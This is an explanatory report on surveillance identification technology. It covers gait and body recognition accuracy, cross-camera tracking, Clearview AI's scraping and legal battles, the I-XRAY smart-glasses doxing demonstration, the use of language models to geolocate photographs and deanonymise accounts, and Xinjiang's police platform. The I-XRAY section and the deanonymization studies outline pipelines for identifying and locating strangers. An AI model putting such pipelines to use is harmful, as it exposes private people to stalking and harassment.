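where A is a mixture of the three scores that relies mainly on the face, and B is a mixture that relies mainly on gait and body shape. The system learns both mixtures from examples. Suppose a candidate scores 0.9 on A and 0.4 on B. With a clear face and a w of 0.8, the combined score is 0.80. With a blurred face and a w of 0.1, it is 0.45. On an earlier version of the BRIAR test, this method missed 42.9% of people in open-set searches, compared with 49.1% for a simpler way of combining the scores.

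### Why gait can succeed 93% of the time and miss 76% of people

The table gives FarSight's results on the harder BRIAR clips, which were filmed from long distances or steep angles. The closed-set columns show how often the right person was among the top 20 candidates. The open-set columns show how often the system missed someone who was in the gallery, at a threshold where 1% of searches for people outside the gallery wrongly returned a match.

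| Used for matching | Top 20, face visible | Missed, face visible | Top 20, no usable face | Missed, no usable face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 80.0% | 57.1% | 42.9% | 82.5% |
| Gait | 93.2% | 75.9% | 90.6% | 78.3% |
| Body shape | 82.9% | 83.1% | 79.1% | 86.6% |
| All three | 95.5% | 44.9% | 91.0% | 69.3% |

Using gait alone on clips where faces were visible, one program ranked the right person in the top 20 in 93.2% of closed-set searches. On the same clips, it missed 75.9% of the people it should have found in the open-set test.

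The closed-set test is much easier because the person is always in the gallery, and the software succeeds if it ranks them anywhere in the top 20 of about 880 people. The true match can have a low score as long as most strangers score even lower. In the open-set test, the true match must score high, because the threshold has to exclude the best-scoring stranger in 99 out of 100 searches.

NIST's formula from earlier shows roughly how strict that is. If 1 − (1 − f)^880 = 0.01, the false match rate f is about one in 88,000. In 1:1 comparisons, FarSight's gait program accepted 66.3% of true pairs at a threshold that also accepted one stranger in 1,000. At the much stricter threshold of the open-set search, it found only 24.1% of people.

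Gait did better than the face at ranking people but worse in the open-set test, probably because many people have a similar build and walk. Gait can rule out most of a gallery, but it leaves a group of people with similar scores. A sharp face can score far above any stranger's, though a blurred one helps very little. Combining all three methods cut the misses to 44.9%, well below the rate for any one alone.

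A street is much more like the open-set test, because most passers-by are not on a watchlist. If 10,000 people walked past a camera and ten of them were on a watchlist as long as the BRIAR gallery, FarSight's combined accuracy would let it find five or six of the ten. It would also raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly 19 in 20 alerts would be wrong. In London, only about one in 200 alerts from live face cameras was false. Those cameras have the far easier task of filming people at close range, but a 1% false alarm rate is still much too high for a busy street. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but make FarSight miss even more people on the watchlist.

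The closed-set figure is more relevant when investigators know the person belongs to a limited group, such as the employees in a building that night, and can look through 20 candidates themselves.

NIST also tested FarSight independently in an evaluation of video face recognition that used BRIAR footage and one frontal photograph of each person. Liu and colleagues report that FarSight missed 32% of people at the same 1% false alarm rate, while two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. The gallery included better pictures than the one used for the table, so the 32% is not directly comparable with the 44.9%.

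### Results at an unfamiliar site

FarSight's training data included BRIAR footage of thousands of other people in conditions much like those of the test. A police force that buys gait software will use it on streets that were not in the training data. Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026), in *GaitFace*, tested conditions closer to that, with support from Frontex, the European Union's border agency. They filmed 70 volunteers outdoors at distances of up to 100 metres, in two sessions several weeks apart, with cameras on the ground floor and third floor of a building. The gallery held one ordinary walk per person from one session, and the probes came from the other. In some probes the volunteers carried a bag, pretended to make a phone call or wore a different jacket.

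The best gait program put the right person first in 28.7% of closed-set searches, averaged over walking directions, and in 23.8% when the jacket changed. Guessing would have succeeded about 1.4% of the time, so the walks contained information about identity, but most of the first choices were wrong.

The most surprising result came from BiggerGait, a program that uses colour images and a large vision model. It averaged 93.3% on CCPG, a benchmark in which 200 people change clothes, but the version trained on CCPG averaged between 3% and 11% on the new footage. Komaty and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to differences between the two sets of footage.

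Their test was deliberately hard. They never compared two walks in the same direction, and none of the programs had trained on footage from the site. They also counted only the top-ranked match, while Liu and colleagues counted the top 20, so the 28.7% and the 93.2% are not directly comparable. Even so, a buyer should not expect a program to do as well on a new street as it did on a benchmark.

Face recognition in the same study depended mostly on the lens. A zoom camera on the third floor, 100 metres away, captured faces of about 210 by 250 pixels, and all four face programs missed fewer than 3% of true matches. Ordinary cameras on the same floor captured faces of about 18 by 22 pixels, smaller than the size at which Grother showed strangers starting to get high scores. With those pictures, at the threshold where false matches and missed matches were equally common, the programs got 37%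 to 44% of comparisons wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. From the ground floor, without zoom, the best programs accepted about 80% of true matches after combining 40 frames.

The volunteers had stopped and looked towards the zoom camera, which few passers-by would do. Even so, a better lens would probably help more than today's gait software in recognising people 100 metres away.

### Later results

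Gait programs have improved quickly on standard benchmarks. One of the largest is GREW, which according to *DPAGait* (2026) contains 128,000 real-world sequences of 26,000 people. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026) lists a first-choice accuracy on GREW of 46.3% for GaitSet, a 2019 program, and 80.0% for one from 2024. But the two programs that did best in the GaitFace study were both trained on GREW, so a large and varied training set did not solve the problem of working at an unfamiliar site.

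The newest results, from November 2026, show the same gap. *Identity World Model* (Ye, Narayan and Patel, 2026) describes a program that predicts how a person's features would change if, for example, they wore a plain grey outfit or were filmed from the side. It then compares two sightings under the same predicted conditions. When people changed their whole outfit, the program put the right person first in 92.3% of searches on the CCPG benchmark after training on other people from that benchmark, but in only 39.4% after training on a different one. BiggerGait fell from 89.8% to 23.2% in the same comparison, so the new method is clearly better. The size of the drop depends on the footage. After the same training, the new program put the right person first in 95.0% of searches on another unfamiliar benchmark, SUSTech1K, and in 79.2% on a third benchmark when people wore coats.

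Zhu and colleagues built a fusion system in which a language model analyzes each clip and selects which recognition programs to run. On the surveillance video mentioned above, the system missed 58.6% of people in open-set searches at a 1% false alarm rate, while face recognition alone missed 98.8%. The improvement came from programs that compare bodies and clothes, because no gait program was available for that footage. On other videos with clear faces, where a gait program was available, the system missed 10.1% and face recognition alone missed 13.0%. Gait alone missed 71.1%, and the language model selected it less often than the other programs. When a camera has a good view of the face, gait adds little to that match.

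### Following someone between cameras

Gait and clothing are probably most useful when cameras capture the face only once along a route. Suppose the woman on the kerb at 17:42, from the start of this account, had left a station ten minutes earlier, and a camera at the exit recorded her face clearly. Five street cameras then filmed her from behind or above. A face search on the station image may produce her name, and software that recognises her body in the other five recordings can then attach that name to her whole walk.

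Cross-camera matching, which researchers usually call person re-identification, means deciding whether two cameras have seen the same person, without necessarily knowing who that person is. It often relies on clothes, which are a good guide to identity over half an hour but a poor one over a month. In results that Ye and colleagues collected for CCPG, a program called AP3D that relies on appearance put the right person first in 91.4% of searches when only the person's bag changed, but in 53.4% when the outfit changed.

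Ye and colleagues also tested their program on real footage, which is harder to match. They used MEVID, a collection of video from 33 cameras in which 158 people change clothes, sit, walk and disappear behind things. The program ranked the right person first in 64.6% of searches, the best result among the programs in their comparison that use small or medium-sized networks. In one example, a conventional program ranked the true match 148th because the person was sitting in one clip and walking in the other, while the new program ranked it first.

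Errors build up if an operator matches each camera's sighting only with the next camera's. If each of the five matches on the woman's route has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9^5, or 59%. Software can do better by comparing every sighting with the clearest one and ruling out people who could not have walked the distance in time. If 1,000 people an hour pass the next camera and she must have reached it within a particular four-minute period, only about 67 of them are candidates. With so few candidates, a program can follow someone down a road even if it would be very poor at finding one person in a city.

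A wrong link can attach one person's name to another's journey, especially if the two wear the same uniform or school blazer. The operator might not notice the error, since the route would look plausible on a map. An independent record, such as a ticket or a phone location, would be a better check than looking at the clothing again.

Cross-camera matching also weakens the British rule that police must immediately delete the face embeddings of passers-by who match nobody. The ordinary video can be kept longer, and body-matching software could search it even where no face is visible.

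Gait usually has to be linked to another form of identification to produce a name. Governments hold passport photographs of most adults, but there is no known national collection of gait recordings. Komaty and colleagues used surveillance footage as their gallery because travellers who register from home cannot easily record a good sample of their own gait. An operator could build a larger gallery from such footage by saving the gait of everyone already identified by a face match, staff badge or ticket. Those people would then be searchable by gait just because they had walked past a camera.

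### Searching an archive by description

Police in Norfolk, Virginia, can search for a car by its colour and roof rack when they have no plate. Video search software lets them search for pedestrians in a similar way. Older products tag each person with simple attributes, such as a red top or a backpack, and the operator filters by tag. Newer ones can accept a written description.

These searches can use a network such as CLIP, which computes similar embeddings for a picture and the words that describe it. Liu and colleagues used CLIP to help train FarSight's body shape program, with 16 pairs of contrasting phrases such as "muscular" and "slender" or "long torso" and "short torso". To search an archive, software computes an embedding for each person in the footage and another for the operator's description, then lists the people whose embeddings are closest to the description's.

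The results are people who fit the description, and there may be many of them, as there were with Dodge Chargers in Detroit. "Dark coat, black rucksack" would match a large share of the people on a railway platform in January. The software will also list the closest figures it has even if the person sought never passed the camera. A description search is therefore very weak evidence of who someone is, but it is a sensible way to decide which footage to watch first, and it can save officers days of work in the search for a missing child.

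### Police use and vendors' claims

Chinese police were early users of gait recognition. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that police in Beijing and Shanghai were using software from Watrix, a Chinese company. Watrix's chief executive said the software could identify people from 50 metres away, even from behind, with 94% accuracy. At the time, it needed about ten minutes to search an hour of video, so it suited recorded footage better than live alerts.

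Watrix's 94% figure means little without knowing the size of the gallery, the camera angles and whether everyone in the test was in the gallery. FarSight's gait program scored almost the same on one measure but missed three-quarters of people on another. A single percentage from a vendor cannot establish that Watrix's software works well, though it may in some places, and it has had eight years to improve.

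Search by clothing has spread with less publicity. BriefCam, a company founded in Israel, sells software that filters video by features such as clothing colour, bags and apparent sex. The news site Disclose reported in 2023 that French police had used it since 2015. NIST regularly publishes tests of commercial face recognition, but there seems to be no comparable public test of commercial clothing or description search, so buyers must rely on the vendor's figures or run their own trials.

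A useful trial would film people in the streets where the force plans to use the software, include many passers-by who are not in the gallery, and wait several weeks before filming the volunteers again. Komaty and colleagues left several weeks between their two sessions, but everyone in their gait test was in the gallery.

### Gait as evidence in court

Courts have mostly dealt with gait evidence from human experts, often podiatrists, who compare footage of an offender with footage of a suspect. In 2011 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales upheld Elroy Otway's murder conviction. At his trial, a podiatrist had compared his walk with that of a man on CCTV. In 2017 the Royal Society and the Royal Society of Edinburgh warned in a guide for judges that the scientific support for this kind of analysis was extremely limited and that there was no evidence that everybody's gait is unique.

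The same person does not always walk in the same way. Seckiner, Mallett and colleagues (2019), in *Forensic Gait Analysis*, list shoes, bags, tiredness, mood, injury, alcohol and even music among the things that can change a person's walk. They found no research on the effect of culture or surroundings. CCTV footage causes further problems because operators often set cameras up to watch a large area and limit the picture quality to save storage. Seckiner and colleagues suggest that police who film a suspect for comparison should have them walk at the same speed as the person on the CCTV. They also call for standard procedures backed by statistics and a database. An expert who notices that the suspect and the person on the CCTV both turn out their left foot still needs to know how common that is.

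Somebody planted pipe bombs near the headquarters of both main political parties in Washington on the eve of the Capitol riot of January 2021, and the FBI released images of the suspect. In November 2025 The Blaze, a conservative news outlet, treated a gait score as an identification and named a former Capitol Police officer as the suspect. Straight Arrow News' *Conservative publication identified a suspect in Jan. 6 pipe bomb case* reports that The Blaze relied on gait analysis and claimed a match of between 94% and 98%.

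The claim was wrong. Raw Story's *MAGA official suffers humiliation as DOJ obliterates high-profile pipe bomb case* (2026) quotes a filing from August in which prosecutors say the FBI investigated the officer and found "zero evidence" connecting her with the bombs. She had been at home when the bomber was out. The Blaze has retracted its story.

Investigators identified a different suspect through other records. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), citing an FBI affidavit, reports that they used card purchases of bomb-making materials, phone tower data and a number-plate reader. Prosecutors say the man, who lives in Virginia, confessed in a recorded interview. He has not been convicted, and ABC News' *Judge sets February trial for man charged with planting pipe bombs* (2026) reports that his trial will begin in February 2027. The August filing opposed his lawyers' request for subpoenas concerning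 the former officer, and was not a ruling on whether gait evidence is reliable.

A "98% match" measures how similar two people appear, not the chance that they are the same person. To estimate that chance, a court would need to know how often strangers match equally well. In FarSight's 1:1 results, for example, the gait program accepted 66.3% of true pairs and 0.1% of pairs of strangers, so a match multiplies the odds that two clips show the same person by roughly 663 (0.663 ÷ 0.001).

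If other evidence has narrowed the suspects to ten equally likely people, a match with one of them would change the odds that this person is the offender from 9 to 1 against to about 74 to 1 in favour. If the offender could be any of five million adults in a region, the odds after a match would still be about 7,500 to 1 against. A match would add much less if police had picked the suspect for his build and jacket, because a gait program also recognises people partly by those features.

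The program is even weaker as a way of clearing someone. It rejected about a third of true pairs, so a failure to match would only reduce the odds that a suspect is the person on the footage to about a third of what they were.

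## Identifying strangers from public photographs: Clearview AI and the I-XRAY demonstration

A face search can identify someone only if their picture is in the gallery it searches. The government galleries in Britain and Michigan held photographs from arrests, driving licences and passport applications. Clearview AI, a New York company founded in 2017, built its gallery from the web, so anyone whose face appears on a public page, in any country, may be in it. The company sells searches to police and other government agencies. Other companies sell face searches to the public, and in 2024 two students used one of these services to identify strangers they had filmed with smart glasses.

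### How Clearview collects faces

The Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a British ruling discussed below, describes how Clearview collects images, based on evidence from the company's lawyer. Programs called scrapers visit public web pages and copy the images. Software discards pictures without a face and computes embeddings from the rest. Clearview stores each picture with the address of the page, any caption, and the name and description on the social media profile it came from. It also keeps any information the camera saved in the file, such as the date and time.

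The scrapers do not collect password-protected images, and they skip Snapchat and TikTok for technical reasons. Website owners can post a file to ask automated visitors to stay away. Clearview's own scraper skips sites whose file excludes search engines, but the company also buys images from contractors whose scrapers ignore such files.

A Clearview customer uploads a picture of a face, called the probe, and receives up to 120 pictures in order of similarity, with links to the pages they came from. A green circle marks a very close likeness, and an amber circle marks a weaker one. If no picture scores high enough, the search returns nothing. The customer can also ask for an alert when Clearview's scrapers later find another picture of the same face. Clearview keeps the probe after the search, even when it is a street camera's picture of a passer-by.

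People who have never posted a picture can be in the gallery, because a friend, a school or a local newspaper may have put one online, and face detection software also picks out people in the background. In a case the New York Times described in 2021, an American federal agent was trying to identify a man in photographs of child abuse. A Clearview search led to an Instagram picture of two other people at a bodybuilding fair in Las Vegas, with the suspect at the edge of the frame, behind the counter of a stall selling supplements. The agent got his name from the supplements company, and a court later sentenced the man to 35 years in prison.

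The names stored with that picture would have belonged to other people. Any gallery that includes bystanders has this weakness, because the profile attached to a photograph identifies whoever posted it, and a careless investigator could mistake that person for the one in the background.

Clearview's gallery held 20 billion images in March 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images*, and the company now advertises more than 70 billion. In 2022 the tribunal heard an estimate that the gallery was growing by 75 million images a day. At that rate it would have passed 120 billion by now, so either the estimate was too high or the scraping has slowed. These figures count images, and many people appear in more than one.

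At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 70 billion images would produce 70,000 false matches. Clearview therefore needs a far stricter threshold than a police force searching custody photographs. The tribunal records that Clearview's software scored above 99% in a NIST test, but a test on a gallery of millions is not direct evidence of accuracy when searching billions. Having several pictures of each person helps to expose lookalikes.

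### Who uses it, and with what results

Clearview's early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people on their security cameras, but its customers are now government agencies and their contractors. In 2022 it had 3,100 clients in American law enforcement, including the FBI. Pipitone describes a smaller client, the public safety department at Nashville's airport, in *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*. The federal immigration service signed a $9.2 million contract in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The Bureau of Indian Affairs announced that it was buying six accounts for missing-person cases, but Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found that it had already been using the service for months.

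By mid-2024 police had run about two million Clearview searches, twice as many as by March 2023, according to company figures in Biometric Update. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database* reports that by November 2023, 18 Ukrainian government agencies had access to Clearview and had identified more than 230,000 Russian soldiers. Nobody seems to have published a check of how many of those identifications were right.

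Clearview can also help clear people accused of crimes. The New York Times reported in 2022 on Andrew Conlyn, whom Florida prosecutors had charged with killing a friend in a car crash. Conlyn said he had been the passenger and that a passer-by had pulled him from the wreck. A police body camera had filmed the passer-by, but officers never took his name. Conlyn's lawyer used Clearview to identify the man, who confirmed Conlyn's account, and prosecutors dropped the case. Conlyn might well have gone to prison if the camera had not happened to film his rescuer or if Clearview's gallery had not included the man.

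But the New York Times reported that a sheriff's office had relied on a Clearview match in the case, mentioned earlier, of the man jailed for a week over thefts in Louisiana. He lived in Georgia and said he had never been to Louisiana.

These cases show that Clearview can identify people whom a search of government galleries would have missed, and that police can misuse its results in the familiar way. They do not show how often Clearview succeeds, and neither the company nor its customers publish a success rate.

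### The defence that the photographs are public

Clearview calls its product a search engine for faces. Its co-founder, Hoan Ton-That, argued in 2020 that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave the company a right to use public information. On this view, the software only saves time for a detective, who is already allowed to look at any public web page.

The argument is fairly strong for a picture that someone posted of themselves under their own name. It is weaker for the man behind the counter or a child in a school's team photograph, who did not choose to have the picture published. Being able to open a page is also different from being able to find it from a stranger's face. A photograph captioned "Summer fair, 2014" may have been public for years without helping anybody identify the people in it. As Vlačihová recounts in *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"), the French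 regulator took the view in 2021 that people who appear on public websites do not reasonably expect a company to turn their pictures into a face recognition system for the police.

American courts have been more receptive to Clearview. The Seventh Circuit's *In re* (2026), an appeal ruling on a class action against the company, notes that nobody accused Clearview of getting the pictures by hacking or trickery. Objectors to the settlement had not named any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated. The judges left it to legislatures to weigh solved crimes against lost privacy.

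### Illinois and the American settlements

Illinois is the main exception. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get consent before they collect a faceprint, and it lets people claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The ACLU sued Clearview under the act and settled in May 2022. The settlement permanently bars the company from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with the act. Clearview also agreed not to work with Illinois police for five years and to let residents opt out.

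Clearview said it would block pictures taken in Illinois as well. It identifies them by location data in the image file and by clues such as "Chicago" in a web address. But only about 2% of its images had location data in January 2022, because social media sites usually remove it when people upload a picture. Most photographs taken in Illinois would therefore pass the filter.

The class action against Clearview covers everyone in the United States whose face is or was in the database. A mediator told the court that the company could not pay even tens of millions of dollars, so the lawyers negotiated a payment equal to 23% of Clearview's value, due if the company was sold or listed on a stock exchange. At the January 2024 valuation of $225 million, that was about $52 million. The settlement put no new limits on what Clearview does.

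All eight original class representatives refused to agree to the settlement, and the lead lawyers replaced them. The trial judge approved it in March 2025. Two class members, represented by the campaign group Public Citizen, appealed. They objected that the settlement was "transforming victims into shareholders", because people who had sued to stop the scraping would now profit from its growth.

The appeal court vacated the settlement on 13 July 2026, for a different reason. Illinois residents were to get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. Nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people getting one share. The judges found nothing inherently wrong with paying in equity or leaving out an injunction, so a new settlement could do both. The case has gone back to the trial court.

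### Unpaid fines in Europe

European regulators have been much harsher, with little effect. Under European data protection law, a faceprint used to identify someone belongs to a special category of data that companies may process only in limited circumstances. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Vlačihová puts the total, including Britain's fine, at about €107 million, and reports that the Greek authorities could not serve their decision on Clearview.

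Clearview has no office in the European Union. It has not paid the fines and did not contest most of them, according to the CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. The EU has since banned the untargeted scraping of faces (covered in a later section), but the ban alone does not solve the problem of collecting fines from a company with nothing in Europe to seize.

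In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) describes the complaint as a test of whether criminal law can work where fines have had limited success. Managers who want to travel to Europe may find a criminal case harder to ignore than a fine, but prosecutors would first have to take up the complaint.

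### The British rulings on jurisdiction

Clearview has appealed only in Britain, where the ICO fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. British police had tried the service in 2019 and 2020, running 721 searches, but by the time of the fine all of Clearview's customers were outside the UK.

UK data protection law applies to a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. The First-tier Tribunal decided in 2023 that Clearview's customers were monitoring behaviour, because search results can reveal where someone was, whom they were with, what job they do and whether they smoke. But it held that the law did not cover work done for foreign police and security agencies, so the ICO had no power to fine the company.

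The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision in October 2025. It held that the exclusion did not protect a private company just because its customers were governments. It also held that automatically collecting, sorting and storing data can count as "monitoring", even if nobody is watching, when the data may later be used to profile someone. This matters beyond Clearview because most of the systems described so far collect data before anyone looks at it.

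Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's arguments that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. The order would be hard to follow because Clearview cannot tell from a face where someone lives. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports the campaign group Privacy International's reply that only governments can claim the legal protection given to governments. The court has yet to rule. If the ICO wins, the first tribunal must still decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was justified.

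### Face search for anyone: PimEyes and I-XRAY

Limits on who can buy Clearview's service do not affect companies that sell face search to the public. The best known is PimEyes, a website where a subscriber uploads a picture of a face and gets back other pictures of it from around the web, with links. PimEyes says people should use it to find pictures of themselves, but the software cannot check whose face a subscriber has uploaded. In 2022 Kashmir Hill of the New York Times tried it on a dozen colleagues, with their consent. It found photographs of all of them, including some they had never seen.

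In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected face search to a camera and called the result I-XRAY. They wore Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which look much like ordinary glasses, and sent the video to a computer. Software there picked out faces and passed them to a public face search engine. The students used a language model to search the resulting web pages for a name. People-search websites then supplied possible addresses, phone numbers and names of relatives, which appeared on the wearer's phone.

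In their video, the students use I-XRAY on classmates and on strangers on public transport. One of them greets a woman by name and claims to have met her through a local charity whose website had her picture, and she believes him. The students did not release the code, but they published instructions on how people can remove themselves from the services involved.

I-XRAY showed that two students could use services already on sale to automate every step from seeing a person to finding their address. A patient person could have done the same by hand, but not while standing in front of the stranger. The deception of the woman from the charity is perhaps the most useful part of the video, because it depends on getting the facts in seconds.

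The demonstration did not measure how often this works. A video of successes leaves out the people the search missed or misnamed. Each step can fail, and if the face search, the name and the address were each right 80% of the time, the final address would be right about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). A common name makes the last step much less reliable, since a people-search site may list dozens of people who share it. The method also needs a close, clear view of the face and a web page that connects that face to a name, so it would work better on a professor than on someone with no public profile.

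The glasses themselves did not recognise anyone. Meta correctly pointed out that the students' software would work with pictures from any camera, but glasses make it easier to film a stranger at close range without attracting attention. They have a small light that shows when they are recording, but the news site 404 Media reported in 2025 that a hobbyist was disabling it for customers for $60.

### Data brokers as the last link

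Someone who knows a stranger's name can find their address without face recognition. Data brokers combine information from property deeds, voter rolls, court files and marketing lists into profiles of people, which they sell. People-search sites offer this service to the public. For a few dollars or for free, they provide a person's current and past addresses, age, phone numbers and relatives.

Each of those facts may be lawful to publish, and the sites have ordinary uses, such as finding a lost relative or a debtor. But the sites also help people who mean harm. The man accused of killing the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband in June 2025 had a list of people-search sites in his notes, according to an FBI affidavit.

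Removing a profile from one site leaves it on the others, and it can reappear when a broker buys fresh data. California has tried to fix this by letting residents send a single deletion request to every registered broker. Residents could sign up from January 2026, and brokers had to start deleting in August. Brokers may keep some public records, so the system will reduce what a stranger can find but won't remove all of it. Looking people up through data brokers is probably the step in I-XRAY that a legislature can most easily weaken, because it depends on businesses that can be registered and inspected.

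### Glasses and doorbells in 2026

Device makers are now moving towards offering face recognition themselves. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was planning a feature for its glasses, called Name Tag internally, that would tell wearers who somebody was. Meta was not planning to let wearers look up just anyone, and was considering limits such as recognising only people the wearer is connected to on its services, or people with a public account on one of them.

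Under the first limit, the feature would mainly help people who are bad with names, while under the second it would let wearers identify strangers who have public accounts. Meta could also do this with far more reliable data than the students had, because its users have told it their names. EssilorLuxottica, which makes the glasses, sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, so even a modest feature would be used in many public places.

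Amazon's Ring introduced face recognition for its doorbells in the United States in December 2025. The feature, Familiar Faces, lets an owner label up to 50 regular visitors, and alerts then name them when they come to the door. It is off by default, and Ring says it deletes unlabelled faces after 30 days. Ring did not offer it in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, which have stricter laws on face data.

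With only 50 faces in this gallery, even a mediocre false match rate causes few mistakes. The difficulty is consent. The owner switches the feature on, but the software has to compute an embedding of every courier and passer-by to check whether they are on the list, as the software in live police cameras does.

Public opposition can still change these products. During the 2026 Super Bowl, Ring advertised a feature that searches neighbours' cameras for a lost dog, and many viewers saw how it might be used to look for a person. Within days Ring cancelled a planned partnership with Flock, a company that makes licence plate readers. The partnership would have made it easier for police to ask camera owners for footage.

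### Working out where a photograph was taken

A street camera's picture comes with a place and time, but a picture from the web usually does not, as Clearview's 2% figure shows. Investigators have long worked out the missing details from shop signs, road markings and skylines. AI models that handle both images and text can now do some of this work.

In *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Luo and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model 50 real photographs. The model placed 60% of them within a mile of where they were taken. In a larger test with 500 photographs, such reasoning models consistently did better than untrained people.

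Models can locate some types of photograph much more accurately than others. Grainge and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on four collections of images and found that they did poorly on ordinary street views but reached 61% accuracy on pictures like those people post on social media. This is probably because people tend to photograph distinctive places, which contain far more clues to their location than a blank wall or a stretch of suburban road.

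In 2025, the investigative group Bellingcat ran a test closer to its own work, giving 20 models the same 25 travel photographs. The best model, from OpenAI, beat Google's image search, but models also gave wrong answers confidently. All these models are now more than a year old, and current ones are probably better.

An error rate of 40% is tolerable for an investigator who treats the answer as a lead and compares the picture with street-level images of the site, but far too high for anyone who adds the guess to a database as a fact. Even a correct answer gives only the place, and someone may post a picture years after taking it.

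### Linking anonymous accounts to names

A face search sometimes leads to an account under an invented name. Clearview is testing a tool that would then automatically research the person's online identity, background and associates (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*). According to Lacsina, in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, the tool can suggest possible addresses, employers and aliases.

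The best measurements of this kind of linking involve text alone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave Hacker News users' comments, with direct identifiers removed, to a language model with web access. The model correctly named 67% of 338 users, and about one in ten of the names it gave was wrong. The same work would have taken a human investigator hours.

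They also built a system for matching accounts across two large databases. A language model reads everything posted from an account and extracts clues, such as a city, a job or a hobby. The system turns the clues into an embedding and looks for the nearest embeddings in the other database. A model then compares the leading candidates in detail and rejects weak matches. This closely resembles a face search whose results are reviewed by a person, except that software also does the reviewing.

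In the best result, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it reported were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy. If 1,000 accounts had a true match, the system would link about 680 correctly and about 76 wrongly.

These results may overstate how well the method works. To check the answers, Lermen and colleagues needed people whose identity they already knew, so for Hacker News they used people who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. Such people are probably less guarded than people trying to hide. In other tests, they split one person's Reddit history in two or compared the same person's comments in different film forums. These sets of comments are more alike than a work profile and a private account would be.

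Even people who were promised anonymity can sometimes be identified. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. Tianshi Li took 24 of the interviews with scientists and used ordinary language models with web search to look for the research described in them. The models linked six of the 24 to particular publications, and in some cases that was enough to identify the person interviewed. A quarter is a high failure rate for a dataset that is meant to be anonymous, and the interviews can't be withdrawn from everyone who has downloaded them.

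## Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Police in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China, usually have a person's name already, whereas Clearview's customers have to find it from a face. Residents must show a national identity card at checkpoints, petrol stations and many other places, and the card number links each visit to the government's population register. A police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) gathers these records and picks out people for officials to investigate. In 2017 and 2018 the authorities sent many of those people to detention camps.

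About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. The fullest account of the platform is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a study of the phone app that officials use to send information to the platform and receive its alerts. Journalists and researchers have also obtained leaked Communist Party bulletins, a police database and a list of detainees.

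### How researchers studied the app

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and asked Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. The researchers had no password and never connected to the platform's servers, so they saw the forms officials fill in but nobody's data. They rebuilt some pages as screenshots, which somebody who knew the app recognised, and worked out others from the code. The app's digital certificate matched that of another app from the same developer, a company then owned by CETC, a state-owned military contractor. CETC did not answer questions.

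The study's one known mistake was stating, in its first edition, that the app used face recognition from Face++, a Chinese company. Biometric Update reports that Human Rights Watch later found that the Face++ code did not work and published a correction. Any other function known only from the code also calls for caution, because a form in an app does not prove that officers fill it in. The leaked files are useful partly because they show officers acting on the platform's alerts.

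### What goes into the platform

| Source | What it records | What links it to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Identity card, face, identifying numbers of phones | Card number, face or phone |
| Petrol stations | Number plate, driver's identity card, time | Card number and vehicle register |
| Street cameras | Video, in some places with face recognition | Face |
| "Wi-Fi sniffers" | Identifying addresses of phones and computers | Device |
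| Electricity meters | Consumption | Household |
| Parcel deliveries | Recipient, phone number, X-ray picture of the parcel | Name and phone number |
| Home visits and street stops | Height, blood type, car, bank account, relatives, religious activity | Card number |

Human Rights Watch compiled these inputs from the app and from procurement documents, which show what the authorities ordered but not how well it worked. Most joins are exact matches on the identity card number, so face recognition matters less here than it did in Detroit or on British streets. In the app, it mainly checks whether a person matches the photograph on their card.

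People passing through a checkpoint know they are showing a card or their face. Some checkpoints also have machines called "data doors", which collect the identifying numbers of people's phones without their knowledge. If police later find one of those numbers somewhere else, they can add that place to their record of the person's movements.

Police also search phones directly. The Intercept's *Millions of Leaked Police Files Detail Suffocating Surveillance of China's Uyghur Minority* (2021) describes a police database from Ürümqi, the regional capital, with close to 250 million rows. In one week in April 2018, officers in a single precinct, in an area of about 30,000 people, plugged 2,057 people's phones into a device that copies contacts and messages and looks for banned files. They also ran face recognition on 935 people. The officers reported no suspects that week but filed 237 intelligence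 reports. The phone data goes into the platform even when a search finds nothing.

### What the platform flags

The app lists 36 types of people for special attention. Some have a plausible connection with violence, such as relatives of people who blew themselves up. Others have gone on pilgrimage to Mecca without permission, collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", used an unusual amount of electricity or seldom used their front door. Officers also look for 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp.

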